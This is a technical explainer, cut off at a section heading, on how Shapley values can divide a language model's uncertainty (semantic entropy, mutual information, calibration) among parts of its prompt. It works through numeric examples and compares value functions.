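# Attributing a language model's uncertainty to parts of its input with Shapley values

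## Uncertainty, entropy and the Shapley value

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time and usually chooses each piece partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. The spread of those answers is a common measure of the model's uncertainty. Uncertainty attribution divides that measure among the words or phrases of the question to show users how much each contributes. One way to divide it is to use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint profit among the people who earned it.

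The question "Who is the president of this country?", an example from *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), has no single right answer without context, because the asker could mean any country and any date. Even a model with perfect knowledge of politics would have to guess. A good uncertainty measure will correctly give the question a high score, but the user also needs to know that the problem is "this country" and not "president". In *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) criticize earlier measures in general for giving one score for the whole answer or the whole input, without indicating which part to revise. A user can find the problem unaided in a seven-word question, but it is harder to find in a page of symptoms. Rewording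 the input is often the only remedy available, since most people use these models through an interface that does not let them change the model itself.

### Turning text into countable answers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a complete answer $s$ is the product of these:

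$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

A language model gives every possible answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. For example, if the first token of a two-token answer has a probability of 0.8 and the second has a probability of 0.5 given the first, the answer has a probability of 0.4. Researchers cannot list every possible answer because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. Instead, they run the same prompt several times and examine the sampled answers.

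The sampled answers need to be grouped by meaning before they are counted, because a model that sometimes writes "Paris" and sometimes "It's Paris" is not uncertain about the capital of France. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) groups answers into semantic clusters. Two answers go into the same cluster if a small language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. When the researchers labelled 300 answers by hand to check these judgments, the small model was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. The probability of a cluster is the sum of the probabilities of the strings in it.

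*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten samples per question were enough for short answers. It also describes a version of semantic entropy that does not need token probabilities, which are unavailable for some commercial models. This version uses each cluster's share of the answers as its probability, so a cluster with seven of the ten answers gets a probability of 0.7.

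Clustering can introduce errors that no later calculation can correct. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and to "1 October 1998" in others. The clustering step treated these as different answers, so the model was measured as uncertain although, for most purposes, it was not.

### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

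Entropy turns the cluster probabilities into one number. Write $Y$ for the answer, with each possible value $y$ a cluster. Then

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

The unit is the bit. One certain answer has an entropy of 0 bits, two equally likely answers have 1 bit and four have 2. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of clustering with three strings whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the strings are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 1.36 bits. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the first two merge into a cluster with probability 0.9 and the entropy drops to 0.47 bits. (Their own figures, 0.94 and 0.33, use natural logarithms.)

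Farquhar and colleagues found that merging strings into clusters made entropy better at predicting which answers would be wrong. They tested this across 30 combinations of task and model, scoring the predictions by the chance that a wrong answer has a higher entropy than a right one. Entropy over clusters scored 0.790 and entropy over raw strings scored 0.691, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

Conditional entropy is the average entropy that remains once some further fact is known. Suppose "this country" can mean only France or Peru, with equal chances. If the model is told that it means France, it always gives the same name, so 0 bits of entropy remain. If the model is told that it means Peru, which has changed presidents often, it splits evenly between two names, so 1 bit remains. The conditional entropy is the average of the two, 0.5 bits.

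Now pool the answers from both versions. One name has a probability of 1/2 and two names have 1/4 each, which makes 1.5 bits. Learning the country therefore lowers the entropy from 1.5 bits to 0.5 on average, and this fall of 1 bit is the mutual information between the answer and the clarification. With $C$ for the clarification and $c$ for one of its values, the general statement is

$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H(Y \mid x, c)\big]$$

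where $I$ is the mutual information and $\mathbb{E}_c$ stands for the average over clarifications.

Mutual information is an average reduction in uncertainty and is never negative, but learning a single fact can increase uncertainty. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A variable $X$ equals 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. A second variable $Y$ equals 1 with probability 0.75 when $X$ is 1, and with probability 0.5 when $X$ is 0. Before $X$ is known, the entropy of $Y$ is about 0.88 bits. Learning that $X$ is 0 raises it to 1 bit, and learning that $X$ is 1 lowers it to about 0.81 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each case, is about 0.85 bits, slightly below the starting point. Clarifying a prompt can likewise raise a model's uncertainty if the clarification selects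 a reading on which the model has little information.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The 1 bit that disappears when the user names the country and the half bit that remains are different kinds of uncertainty and need different remedies. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world, for example from noisy data or phrases with several meanings. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that no amount of training data would remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and more or better data can reduce it. Hou and colleagues give the example "What is 2+3?". A model that is uncertain about the answer has not learned arithmetic, and rewording the question is unlikely to help. The user can address mostly aleatoric uncertainty by making the question more concrete,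 and mostly epistemic uncertainty by supplying the missing knowledge or adapting the model.

Hou and colleagues interpret the mutual information with the clarifications as the aleatoric part and the remainder as an estimate of the epistemic part. By this interpretation, the president question has 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and half a bit of epistemic uncertainty. They acknowledge that the "epistemic" label is right only if ambiguity in the input is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, and that even then it departs from the term's traditional meaning.

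The traditional meanings of "epistemic" and "aleatoric" come from a Bayesian calculation that uses the same algebra with a different variable. Instead of many clarifications of one prompt, it considers many versions of one model, each with slightly different parameters. The mutual information between the answer and the parameters is the epistemic part, since it reflects disagreement among the versions, and the average entropy within each version is the aleatoric part. Under this scheme the semantic entropy of a single model is aleatoric by definition, as *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) observes. The half bit of uncertainty about Peru is therefore epistemic in the clarification scheme and aleatoric in the Bayesian one. Both calculations are correct, because the labels depend on what one varies and what one holds fixed.

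In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) go further and call the two-way split too crude for language models. They propose four sources of uncertainty instead: the input, the parameters, the probabilities of the next token, and the procedure that picks a token from those probabilities. Attribution to the prompt concerns the uncertainty that clarifying the prompt would remove, and the amount of that uncertainty doesn't depend on how it is labelled.

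### Calibration

Entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, regardless of which are true. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten has an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method catches answers that are wrong and arbitrary but misses errors that a model has learned and repeats consistently.

To connect the spread with the truth one needs a further idea, calibration, which applies to confidence. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, separate confidence from uncertainty. Confidence is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that one particular answer is correct. Uncertainty is a property of the whole distribution of answers, need not lie between 0 and 1, and is not a probability of being right. Confidence scores are perfectly calibrated if, for every level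 $t$, the answers with confidence $t$ are correct a fraction $t$ of the time:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = t) = t$$

A calibrated model is wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. A model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions, and so is right half the time, is also perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer 50% confidence.

The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error. One sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps. In the average, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, each bin $B_m$ counts in proportion to the number of answers $|B_m|$ in it:

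$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Say a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence averages 0.90 and it gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75. On the other 40 its confidence averages 0.60 and it gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. The error is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$. The model was overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the error doesn't show this because it uses absolute values, a weakness that *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) notes.

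The share of sampled answers that fall in the largest semantic cluster is a natural confidence score. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested its calibration in over 650 experiments, with 50 samples per question. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were nearly all well calibrated when they answered directly. Models further trained to act as assistants were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Reasoning step by step before answering also made models miscalibrated on mathematics problems. People mostly use assistants, and increasingly ones that reason first, so the spread of such a model's answers needs checking before anybody reads it as a chance of error. Developers' own documents are little help with this, since Hu and colleagues found no calibration metrics in any of the technical reports on major models released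 after GPT-4's.

### The Shapley value

Dividing uncertainty among phrases is difficult because phrases interact. In the president question, the words "this country" leave the country open, and the word "is" leaves the date open. Knowing only the country narrows the answers somewhat if the date could fall anywhere in the past century, and knowing only the date narrows them even less. Knowing both determines the answer, so it isn't obvious how much of the credit belongs to each.

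Lloyd Shapley answered the general form of this question in the early 1950s. His setting is a cooperative game, which consists of a set of players and a value function $v$. The value function gives a number to every coalition, that is, every subset of the players, including the empty one. Here the players are pieces of the prompt, or units, and $v$ might be the number of bits by which the entropy falls when somebody clarifies the units in the coalition. (Other value functions based on entropy are possible, and they divide different quantities.)

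Suppose that clarifying nothing is worth 0, clarifying the country alone is worth 4, the date alone 2, and both together 10, all in tenths of a bit. Let the units arrive one at a time, and credit each with whatever the value gains on its arrival. The credit depends on the order:

| Order of arrival | Credit to "this country" | Credit to "is" |
|---|---|---|
| "this country", then "is" | 4 | 6 |
| "is", then "this country" | 8 | 2 |
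| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 4 |

The Shapley value is the average over all orders, which gives shares of 6 and 4. For $n$ units, with $N$ the set of all of them, the share of unit $k$ is

$$\phi_k = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(A \cup \{k\}) - v(A)\big]$$

The bracket is what $k$ adds to a coalition $A$ of other units. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of $A$ come before $k$. There are $|A|!$ ways to arrange the units before $k$, $(n-|A|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, and $n!$ orders in total. With two units, the fraction is 1/2 for both coalitions that $k$ can join. With three, it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single unit, and 1/3 for the pair.

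The reason to use this average is that no other rule satisfies all four of the axioms that Watson and colleagues set out. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one, which is 10 here. Symmetry requires two units to receive the same share if they add the same amount to every coalition. The null player axiom, which Watson and colleagues call sensitivity, gives a share of zero to a unit that never adds anything. Linearity requires that if one value function is the sum of two others over the same units, each unit's share is the sum of its shares under those two.

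Shapley's own list of axioms was shorter. The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives a version with three axioms, in which efficiency implies the null player axiom. This efficiency axiom says that if a group of players accounts for the whole value by itself, the shares within the group must add up to that value. If one player contributes nothing, then the full set of players is such a group, and so is the set without that player. The shares in both sets add up to the same total, so that player's share must be zero.

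Linearity is the hardest of these axioms to defend as a matter of fairness, but it is convenient. Entropy is the sum of a mutual information and a remainder, so one can divide each part among the inputs separately and add the results. None of the axioms constrains the choice of $v$, so an attribution can satisfy all of them and still divide the wrong quantity.

### Leave-one-out attribution

Leave-one-out attribution is a simpler approach that measures what each unit adds when all the others are already in place. In the example, "this country" adds $10 - 2 = 8$ and "is" adds $10 - 4 = 6$. These sum to 14, although there were only 10 to divide. The excess arises because clarifying both units is worth 4 more than the sum of clarifying each alone, and leave-one-out attribution gives this joint gain to both of them in full, while the Shapley value gives each of them half.

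When units overlap, the error goes the other way. If either clarification alone were worth 10 and both together were still worth 10, removing one would change nothing, so leave-one-out attribution would assign zero to both. The Shapley shares would be 5 each. Lee and colleagues describe a milder case with the sentence "The man in the suit walked into the bank". Once the reader learns that the man is a bank robber, the bank is very unlikely to be a riverbank, so "the bank" seems to contribute less uncertainty than before.

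Leave-one-out attribution remains popular because it takes little computation. For ten units it needs 11 values of $v$, while the exact Shapley value needs 1,024. Its scores do not generally add up to the total, but each one measures what a user would lose by clarifying everything except one phrase.

### Neighbouring methods

Several lines of work have names that are easily confused with this one. Confidence scores on output tokens, which *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines, summarise how concentrated the next-token probabilities are at each point of the response. They therefore apply to the model's words rather than the user's. Attribution of the answer to the prompt measures which words push the model towards a particular answer. A word can matter a great deal to the answer while adding no uncertainty, as "president" does in the question about the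 country.

The method with the most similar name is "Shapley uncertainty", from Zhu, Jin and colleagues' *Shapley Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2025). Its players are the sampled answers, so it scores a set of answers and does not attribute uncertainty to parts of the input. It aims to improve on semantic entropy by accounting for how closely the clusters of answers are related. For example, suppose a model is asked who wrote the "Queen of the Night" aria and usually answers Mozart but sometimes gives another name. Its Shapley uncertainty is 0.40 if the other name is Beethoven and 0.51 if it is Leonardo da Vinci, while semantic entropy is the same in both cases.

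## Choosing which uncertainty to divide

The Shapley value can divide any quantity defined for every coalition, and what the shares mean depends on the quantity. Most attribution software divides a model's prediction, such as a forecast price or the probability of a disease. Watson and colleagues give an example in which shares of the prediction leave out uncertainty entirely. Let $X$ and $Z$ be independent inputs, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let the outcome $Y$ follow a normal distribution with mean $X$ and variance $Z^2$. The best prediction of $Y$ is $X$, so $X$ receives all the credit and $Z$ receives none. Yet $Z$ alone determines how far $Y$ tends to fall from the prediction, and therefore how wide an error bar should be.

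Dividing the entropy gives the opposite result. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its variance, and here it equals $\log_2 Z + 2.05$ bits, which averages 0.60 bits over all values of $Z$. At $Z = 0.5$, the entropy is 1.05 bits. If the value function is the average entropy given the inputs known so far, $Z$ receives the whole difference from the average, about 0.44 bits, and $X$ receives nothing. At $Z = 0.25$, $Z$'s share is about −0.56 bits, because this input is more predictable than most.

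### Six value functions

Entropy can enter a value function in several ways. Watson and colleagues compare six value functions, some new and some from earlier work. In the table below, $x$ is the full input, $x_A$ is the part in coalition $A$, and $p(y \mid x_A)$ is the probability of answer $y$ when only that part is known. $H(Y)$ is the entropy when nothing is known, $H(Y \mid x)$ is the entropy for this input, and $H(Y \mid X)$, with a capital $X$, is the average over all inputs. The true answer is $y^*$.

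| Value function | Value of coalition $A$ | The shares sum to | A positive share means that the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | $-D_{KL}(p(Y \mid x) \,\Vert\, p(Y \mid x_A))$ | $D_{KL}(p(Y \mid x) \,\Vert\, p(Y))$ | brings the prediction closer to the final one |
| Cross-entropy | $\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log_2 p(y \mid x_A)$ | $D_{KL}(p(Y \mid x) \,\Vert\, p(Y))$ | brings the prediction closer to the final one |
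| Information gain | $-H(Y \mid x_A)$ | $H(Y) - H(Y \mid x)$ | lowers the entropy |
| Local conditional entropy | $H(Y \mid x_A)$ | $H(Y \mid x) - H(Y)$ | raises the entropy |
| Averaged entropy | $\mathbb{E}[H(Y \mid X) \mid X_A = x_A]$ | $H(Y \mid x) - H(Y \mid X)$ | makes this input more uncertain than the average input |
| Loss | $-\log_2 p(y^* \mid x_A)$ | $\log_2 p(y^*) - \log_2 p(y^* \mid x)$ | makes the true answer less probable |

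The totals follow from efficiency.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution $q$ is from another distribution $p$:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log_2 \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to record answers drawn from $p$ with a code designed for $q$, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, used it to score a coalition by how well it reproduces the prediction from the whole input. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, had earlier used the cross-entropy, which counts all the bits, not just the extra ones. The two value functions differ by $H(Y \mid x)$, which is the same for every coalition. This term cancels when one coalition's value is subtracted from another's, so the shares are identical.

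Neither of these two value functions measures uncertainty directly. Suppose the full input leaves a model's prediction split evenly between two answers. A word that moves the prediction from high confidence in one answer to that split gets credit for bringing it closer to the final prediction, even though the word raises the entropy. To explain why the model is uncertain, a user therefore needs information gain or local conditional entropy, which are the same quantity with opposite signs.

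Dividing the loss requires the true answer, which is rarely available when somebody asks a language model a real question. The best-known method that divides the loss is LossSHAP. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) classifies it as using the Shapley value, like the standard method, SHAP, which divides the prediction instead. Watson and colleagues describe the loss as equal, up to a constant, to the pointwise mutual information between the true answer and the input. This is true only if the sign is changed, since the loss falls as this information rises.

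An attribution that uses the true answer can also be misleading. Jethani and colleagues describe a hospital discharge summary that contains the phrase "denies chest pain" and implies a 55% chance of readmission. If the patient was readmitted, an attribution computed for that outcome gives "denies" a low score, because the word makes readmission less likely. A doctor who reads only the highest-scoring words then sees "chest pain", which makes the chance of readmission seem to be 80%. Using the model's predicted answer instead only partly solves the problem, since the selected words can still make that prediction look more certain than it is. The KL divergence takes all possible answers into account, so words that support the less likely outcome also receive credit.

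In practice the advantage was less consistent. Jethani and colleagues compared ten methods by how well a model could predict the outcome from the parts of the input that each method scored highest. When the other methods explained the predicted answer, those based on the KL divergence did better on average for heart traces and retinal images, but slightly worse for discharge summaries, the only text in the comparison.

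### Zero shares and cancellation

A relevant unit can still get a share of zero at a particular input, because its effects can cancel. For the KL, cross-entropy, information gain and local entropy value functions, Watson and colleagues prove that a unit carries no information about the answer beyond what a coalition provides if adding it to that coalition changes nothing at every possible input.

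In their example, $X$ and $Z$ are independent coin tosses with values 0 or 1, and $Y$ equals 1 with probability $0.3 + 0.4X - 0.2Z$. Before either is known, the probability that $Y = 1$ is 0.4. Learning that $X = 1$ raises it to 0.6. The more likely value of $Y$ changes from 0 to 1, but the entropy is the same at both probabilities, so $X$ adds no entropy when it comes first. If $Z$ is also 1, the final probability is 0.5, which is equally far from 0.4 and 0.6, so the KL value function gives $X$ no credit for this step either.

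Watson and colleagues show that exact cancellation almost never occurs by chance, because it needs a very particular set of probabilities. But near-cancellation may be common when the probabilities are estimated from limited data, so a small share of the entropy is weak evidence that a word had no effect on the answer.

### Entropy after averaging and the average of the entropies

When part of the input is unknown, there are two ways to combine the predictions for the possible completions. The local conditional entropy is the entropy of the average prediction, while the averaged entropy is the average of the entropies of the individual predictions.

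In the question about the president, the choice of uncertainty changes the sign of the share. The model had 0 bits of entropy for France, 1 bit for Peru and 1.5 bits for the pooled answers. Suppose the user means Peru. Naming Peru lowers the local conditional entropy from 1.5 bits to 1, so its share is −0.5 bits. The averaged entropy starts at 0.5 bits, the mean of the separate entropies, and naming Peru raises it to 1, so its share is +0.5 bits.

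The signs are opposite, and both are correct, because naming Peru removes some doubt about which name the model will give, but Peru is also harder for this model than the average of the two countries. The local conditional entropy better shows what a clarification would achieve, and the averaged entropy shows whether this prompt is more uncertain than similar ones.

Watson and colleagues prove that the gap between the two quantities is a KL divergence, averaged over the possible values of the unknown part. This average is the mutual information between the answer and the missing units, so

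$$H(Y \mid x_A) = \mathbb{E}[H(Y \mid X) \mid X_A = x_A] + I(Y; X_{\bar{A}} \mid x_A)$$

where $\bar{A}$ stands for the units outside $A$. In the example, 1.5 bits is the sum of 0.5 and 1. The gap closes when every unit is known.

A unit can completely determine the answer and still receive a Shapley value of zero when the averaged entropy is divided. Suppose the two possible countries were France and Chile, and the model were certain of the answer for each. The entropy for each country would be zero, so naming the country would leave the average at zero, even though it would reduce the pooled entropy by one bit.

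Watson and colleagues nevertheless use the averaged entropy in all their experiments. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* that it is easier to compute because it needs only the model's predictions for complete inputs, while the local conditional entropy needs a prediction for every incomplete input. If a language model answers a manageable number of completed prompts, the same samples can be used to calculate both. Pooling the answers before calculating the entropy gives the local conditional entropy, while calculating the entropy for each prompt and then averaging gives the averaged entropy.

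Lee and colleagues consider earlier work on entropy and Shapley values limited to models that have a fixed list of inputs and whose predictions are easy to compute. Their value function for language models is the mutual information between the answer and the clarifications. It averages over every reading of a phrase, so "this country" is worth 1 bit whichever country the user has in mind. This suits a user who has not yet clarified anything.

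Variance, another common measure of uncertainty, splits the same way. *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to programs that learn to play tic-tac-toe and Minesweeper. When some squares are hidden, the variance of the final score is the variance that comes from not seeing those squares plus the average variance that would remain if the program saw them all. Because Shapley values are linear, each square's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two parts.

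Farhadyar and colleagues note that the variance from hidden squares is not epistemic in the usual sense, since a perfectly trained program would also have it. They divide the fall in variance, so a positive share means that seeing a square makes the program more certain. When the local conditional entropy is divided instead, a positive share means that seeing the square makes the program less certain, so readers can't interpret the signs in a chart of shares unless its author states the convention.

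### The starting point

All the totals in the table are differences from a starting point. If a model has 1 bit of entropy both before and after it sees the input, the shares of the entropy sum to zero, even though the model is still uncertain. Positive and negative shares may cancel, or every share may be zero.

One solution is to choose a starting point with no uncertainty. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) does this for image classifiers. For each image, the method generates a similar one that the classifier assigns to the same class with almost no entropy. It then moves gradually from the generated image to the real one and adds up each pixel's effect on the entropy along the way. The pixels' shares sum to the difference in entropy between the two images, which is approximately the whole entropy of the real image.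 Shapley values also sum to the difference between a starting point and the full input, but they are computed from coalitions instead of a path.

Perez and colleagues also adapted existing methods, including a version of SHAP, to explain entropy instead of a class score. In one picture from a dog and cat dataset, an adapted method attributed much of the uncertainty to a leash and a human hand. But the simple adaptations generally did poorly in numerical tests. Blurring the highest-ranked pixels in handwritten digits by the smallest amount reported removed at most 12% of the entropy when SHAP used its ordinary starting point, and 52% when it used a generated image. For text, choosing a starting point means choosing what to put in place of a missing word.

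### A worked example with two words

Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and a review contains the words "not" and "great". The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 with neither word, 0.95 with "great" alone, 0.4 with "not" alone, and 0.2 with both. The table shows how different quantities computed from these four probabilities are divided between the two words. All rows except the first are in bits.

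| Quantity | Neither word | "great" | "not" | Both | Share of "great" | Share of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.125 | −0.425 |
| Local conditional entropy | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.72 | −0.48 | +0.20 |
| Cross-entropy value | −1.00 | −3.47 | −0.85 | −0.72 | −1.17 | +1.45 |
| Loss, if the review is negative | 1.00 | 4.32 | 0.74 | 0.32 | +1.45 | −2.13 |

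The word "great" raises the probability by 0.45 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.2 if it is added after "not", an average of +0.125. The word "not" lowers the probability by 0.1 if it is added first and by 0.75 if it is added second, an average of −0.425. The shares sum to −0.3, the change from 0.5 to 0.2, and "not" has by far the larger effect on the answer.

The word "great" has the larger effect on the entropy. It lowers the entropy by 0.71 bits if added first and by 0.25 if added second, an average of 0.48. Adding "not" first lowers the entropy by only 0.03 bits. Adding it after "great" turns a confident positive verdict into a less confident negative one and raises the entropy by 0.44 bits. On average, "not" raises the entropy by 0.20 bits. A tool that highlighted the most influential word would therefore highlight "not" for the answer and "great" for the uncertainty.

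Chen and colleagues describe a similar interaction in a real review: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" has no clear sentiment by itself, so its importance appears only in coalitions with words such as "heartwarming".

Two value functions can have the same total but disagree about the sign of every share. The shares in the cross-entropy row sum to +0.28 bits, and so do the shares of the information gain, which are those of the entropy with the signs reversed. But the information gain gives "great" +0.48 and "not" −0.20, while the cross-entropy gives "great" −1.17 and "not" +1.45. By itself, "great" makes the model very confident of a positive verdict. This lowers the entropy, but the prediction is far from the final one of 80% negative.

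*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and Lusch, 2026) separates the two kinds of explanation for language models. It attributes the response that the model gave using the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, and it also examines entropy, which concerns how many other responses the model might have given.

### Answers of more than one token

The film classifier chooses between two labels, so its answer has only one entropy. A language model's answer usually has many tokens, so we must choose which entropy to calculate before dividing it.

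The choice that needs the least compute is token entropy, which *LProp* (2026) defines as the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over all positions in the answer. It requires only one generated answer and no comparison between answers (*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, 2026). But it measures variation in tokens and not in meaning, so it rises when the model hesitates between "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives this limitation as the reason for moving to entropy over meanings.

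The entropy of the whole sequence treats every distinct string as a separate answer. The chain rule of entropy connects it to the individual tokens. With $S$ for the complete answer, $S_t$ for its token at position $t$ and $S_{<t}$ for the tokens before it,

$$H(S \mid x) = \sum_t H(S_t \mid S_{<t}, x)$$

Each term is an average over the possible beginnings of the answer. A single sampled answer gives the token entropy for only one beginning in each term, so estimating the sum well requires several samples. As *LProp* describes, researchers often sample whole answers and average their negative log-probabilities.

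Sequence entropy tends to rise with length. Each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than one, so the negative log-probability grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, as *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) explains. An instruction such as "explain in detail" could therefore receive a large share of the uncertainty just because it makes the answers longer. The usual correction is to divide each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. The Shapley shares still add up to the change in the corrected score, but that score is no longer the entropy of the answers, and the chain rule above does not apply to it.

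Entropy over meanings has an exact relation to sequence entropy. If every string belongs to one semantic cluster $Y$, the chain rule gives

$$H(S \mid x) = H(Y \mid x) + H(S \mid Y, x)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the wording once the meaning is known. In the earlier example with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the sequence entropy was 1.36 bits and the entropy over meanings was 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.89 bits came from the choice between two ways of saying Paris.

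Because Shapley values are linear, a unit's share of the sequence entropy is its share of the uncertainty about meaning plus its share of the uncertainty about wording. Suppose a user adds "Reply with the name only" to the prompt, and the model writes "Paris" with probability 0.9 and "London" with probability 0.1. If the instruction is the only unit, its share is −0.89 bits for the sequence entropy and zero for the entropy over meanings. Someone who divided the sequence entropy would conclude that the instruction made the model much surer of its answer, when it changed only the phrasing.

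Entropy over meanings is usually the right quantity to divide when a user wants to know which phrase to clarify. It takes more computation than token entropy, because every coalition needs several sampled answers and a clustering step. Token entropy is adequate when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option.

### Uncertainty about the parts and the whole

Entropy over meanings treats a whole answer as one item. Some outputs have parts that matter separately, such as the hourly temperatures in a weather forecast, and a user may want to know which inputs make each part uncertain. Koenen and colleagues propose three levels of attribution for outputs with ordered parts $Y_1, \dots, Y_T$. All three use the averaged entropy, so their shares sum to the difference between the entropy for this input and the average over all inputs.

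The marginal level divides the entropy of each output part considered alone, $H(Y_t \mid x)$. The sequential level divides the entropy of each output part given the earlier ones, $H(Y_t \mid Y_{<t}, x)$. The joint level divides the entropy of the whole output, $H(Y_1, \dots, Y_T \mid x)$.

The chain rule links the sequential and joint levels. Joint entropy is the sum of the sequential entropies for every coalition, so linearity makes an input's joint share the sum of its sequential shares:

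$$\phi_k^{\text{joint}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \phi_k^{(t \mid <t)}$$

The marginal shares do not generally add up to the joint share, because separate entropies count any information that the parts have in common more than once. The excess is the total correlation, which is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy. It is zero when the parts are independent. Koenen and colleagues show that one can divide it in the same way:

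$$\phi_k^{\text{TC}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \phi_k^{(t)} - \phi_k^{\text{joint}}$$

A positive share of the total correlation means that the input makes the parts depend on each other more than they do on average.

Suppose a model is given the prompts "Name a city and its country" and "Name a city and a country", and it names only Paris or Lima and only France or Peru. With either prompt, each city and each country has a probability of one half. With "its", the country always matches the city, so the joint entropy is 1 bit. With "a", the model picks the country independently, so the joint entropy is 2 bits. If the two prompts are equally common, the average joint entropy is 1.5 bits.

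The word "its" therefore has a joint share of −0.5 bits. The word's marginal shares are both zero, because the city and the country each have 1 bit of entropy on their own under either prompt. Someone who looked only at these marginal shares would conclude that "its" had no effect on the uncertainty. At the sequential level, the effect appears in the country, whose entropy given the city is zero with "its" and 0.5 bits on average. The word's share of the total correlation is +0.5 bits.

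*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that any rule satisfying the Shapley axioms for a list of outputs must treat each output separately. Changing how the shares are calculated therefore cannot capture the dependence between outputs without giving up an axiom. The alternative is to change the value function, as Koenen and colleagues do by using joint entropy. Joint entropy is a single number that already includes the dependence, so the ordinary Shapley value can divide it.

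The first test of the method used artificial data with four inputs and four outputs, where the role of each input was known. One input affected only the correlation between the outputs. It received exactly zero at the marginal level but the largest negative shares at the sequential level. Another input affected only the average forecast and received zero at every level, as it should.

They then applied the method to a model that forecasts bicycle rentals in eight two-hour blocks. On one weekend day, the temperature at six in the morning lowered the uncertainty of the whole forecast and strongly increased the dependence between blocks. In a third test, on electricity use, they compared two forecasting models, DeepAR and Chronos, with almost the same average error (0.127 and 0.13). Dependence between time steps accounted for a much larger proportion of the attributions for Chronos than for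 DeepAR. The size of that proportion is uncertain because two ways of estimating the entropies gave substantially different results for Chronos.

All of these tests used forecasting models rather than language models. The chain-rule result should carry over, because a language model also produces its output in order and supplies a distribution for each token given the earlier ones. The marginal level is harder to apply to free text, because the third token may be a name in one answer and a comma in another, whereas the third hour of a forecast is the same hour in every sample. An answer with fixed fields, such as a form with a diagnosis and a dose, would suit the method better.

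## Choosing the units of text and what replaces a missing one

A value function must assign a number to every coalition of units, so the analyst has to choose the units and decide what the model receives when one is missing. A forecasting model has a fixed list of inputs that can serve as the units, but a prompt can be divided in many ways. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between Shapley-based methods to how they define absence.

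### Tokens, words, phrases and sentences

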